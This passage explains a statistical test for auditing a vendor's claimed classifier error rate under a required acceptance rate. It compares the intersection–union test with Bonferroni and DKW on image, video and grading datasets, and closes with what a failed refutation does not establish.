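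They also looked for populations like the one with 15% error everywhere in real data, using three vision-language models that grade answers on a five-point scale. A grade counted as an error if it was more than one point from the human grade. They permitted six rules and set κ to 60%. In every sample they examined, no rule met the limit α for a range of values of α, although the observed population was an average of populations in which some rule met it. The range was typically about five percentage points wide. For one of the models, it shrank to 0.3 percentage points on another dataset, where at least three people had graded each answer. The problem therefore occurs outside constructed examples, but these experiments do not measure how many extra cases are needed to overcome it.

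### Results on real classifiers

To compare the test with a Bonferroni correction, Cieślak and Czyżewski treated the recorded outputs of three image classifiers and a classifier of emotion in video clips as whole populations, so that they knew the true error rates. They set κ to 0.9, allowed four intervals, and tested claims 5 percentage points below the lowest error that any rule could achieve. The table gives the smallest sample size they tried at which the auditor refuted the claim in about 80% of audits or more:

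| Dataset | Lowest achievable error | Intersection–union test | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 7.4% | 500 | 2,500 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 26.2% | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| ImageNetV2 (images) | 19.3% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| CMU-MOSEI (video clips) | 13.6% | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The sample sizes tested were far apart, so the ratios are rough, but Bonferroni clearly needed several times more data. The DKW inequality refuted none of these claims at any sample size tested, because its margin grows with the number of interval endpoints. In the same comparison, the intersection–union test rejected true claims that were exactly at the limit in at most 1.8% of audits, below the 5% allowed.

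A single audit with 5,000 ImageNetV2 images shows how the two methods respond to a longer list:

| Intervals allowed | Number of rules | Lowest observed error | Lower bound, intersection–union | Lower bound, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,650 | 20.0% | 17.8% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 1.96 billion | 19.3% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| 16 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 19.3% | 17.7% | 12.6% |

With 16 intervals, an auditor can refute any claimed error below 17.7% using the intersection–union test, but only claims below 12.6% using Bonferroni. An algorithm avoids checking every rule by finding the one with the fewest errors for each possible number of accepted cases, since that rule has the lowest bound. With four intervals, this took about 2.4 milliseconds.

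### What the auditor cannot conclude

The proofs apply when each outcome is either right or wrong, there is a single required acceptance rate, and the cases are drawn independently from the population in the vendor's claim. The vendor must fix the list without using the audit sample, and a refutation does not cover rules the vendor adds later.

If the auditor cannot refute the claim, the vendor has not earned a certificate, because the claim may be false and the sample too small to show it. In the simulation with 300 cases and a true error of 25% at every score, the auditor failed to refute the false claim of 20% error in more than 95% of audits when rules could use four intervals.
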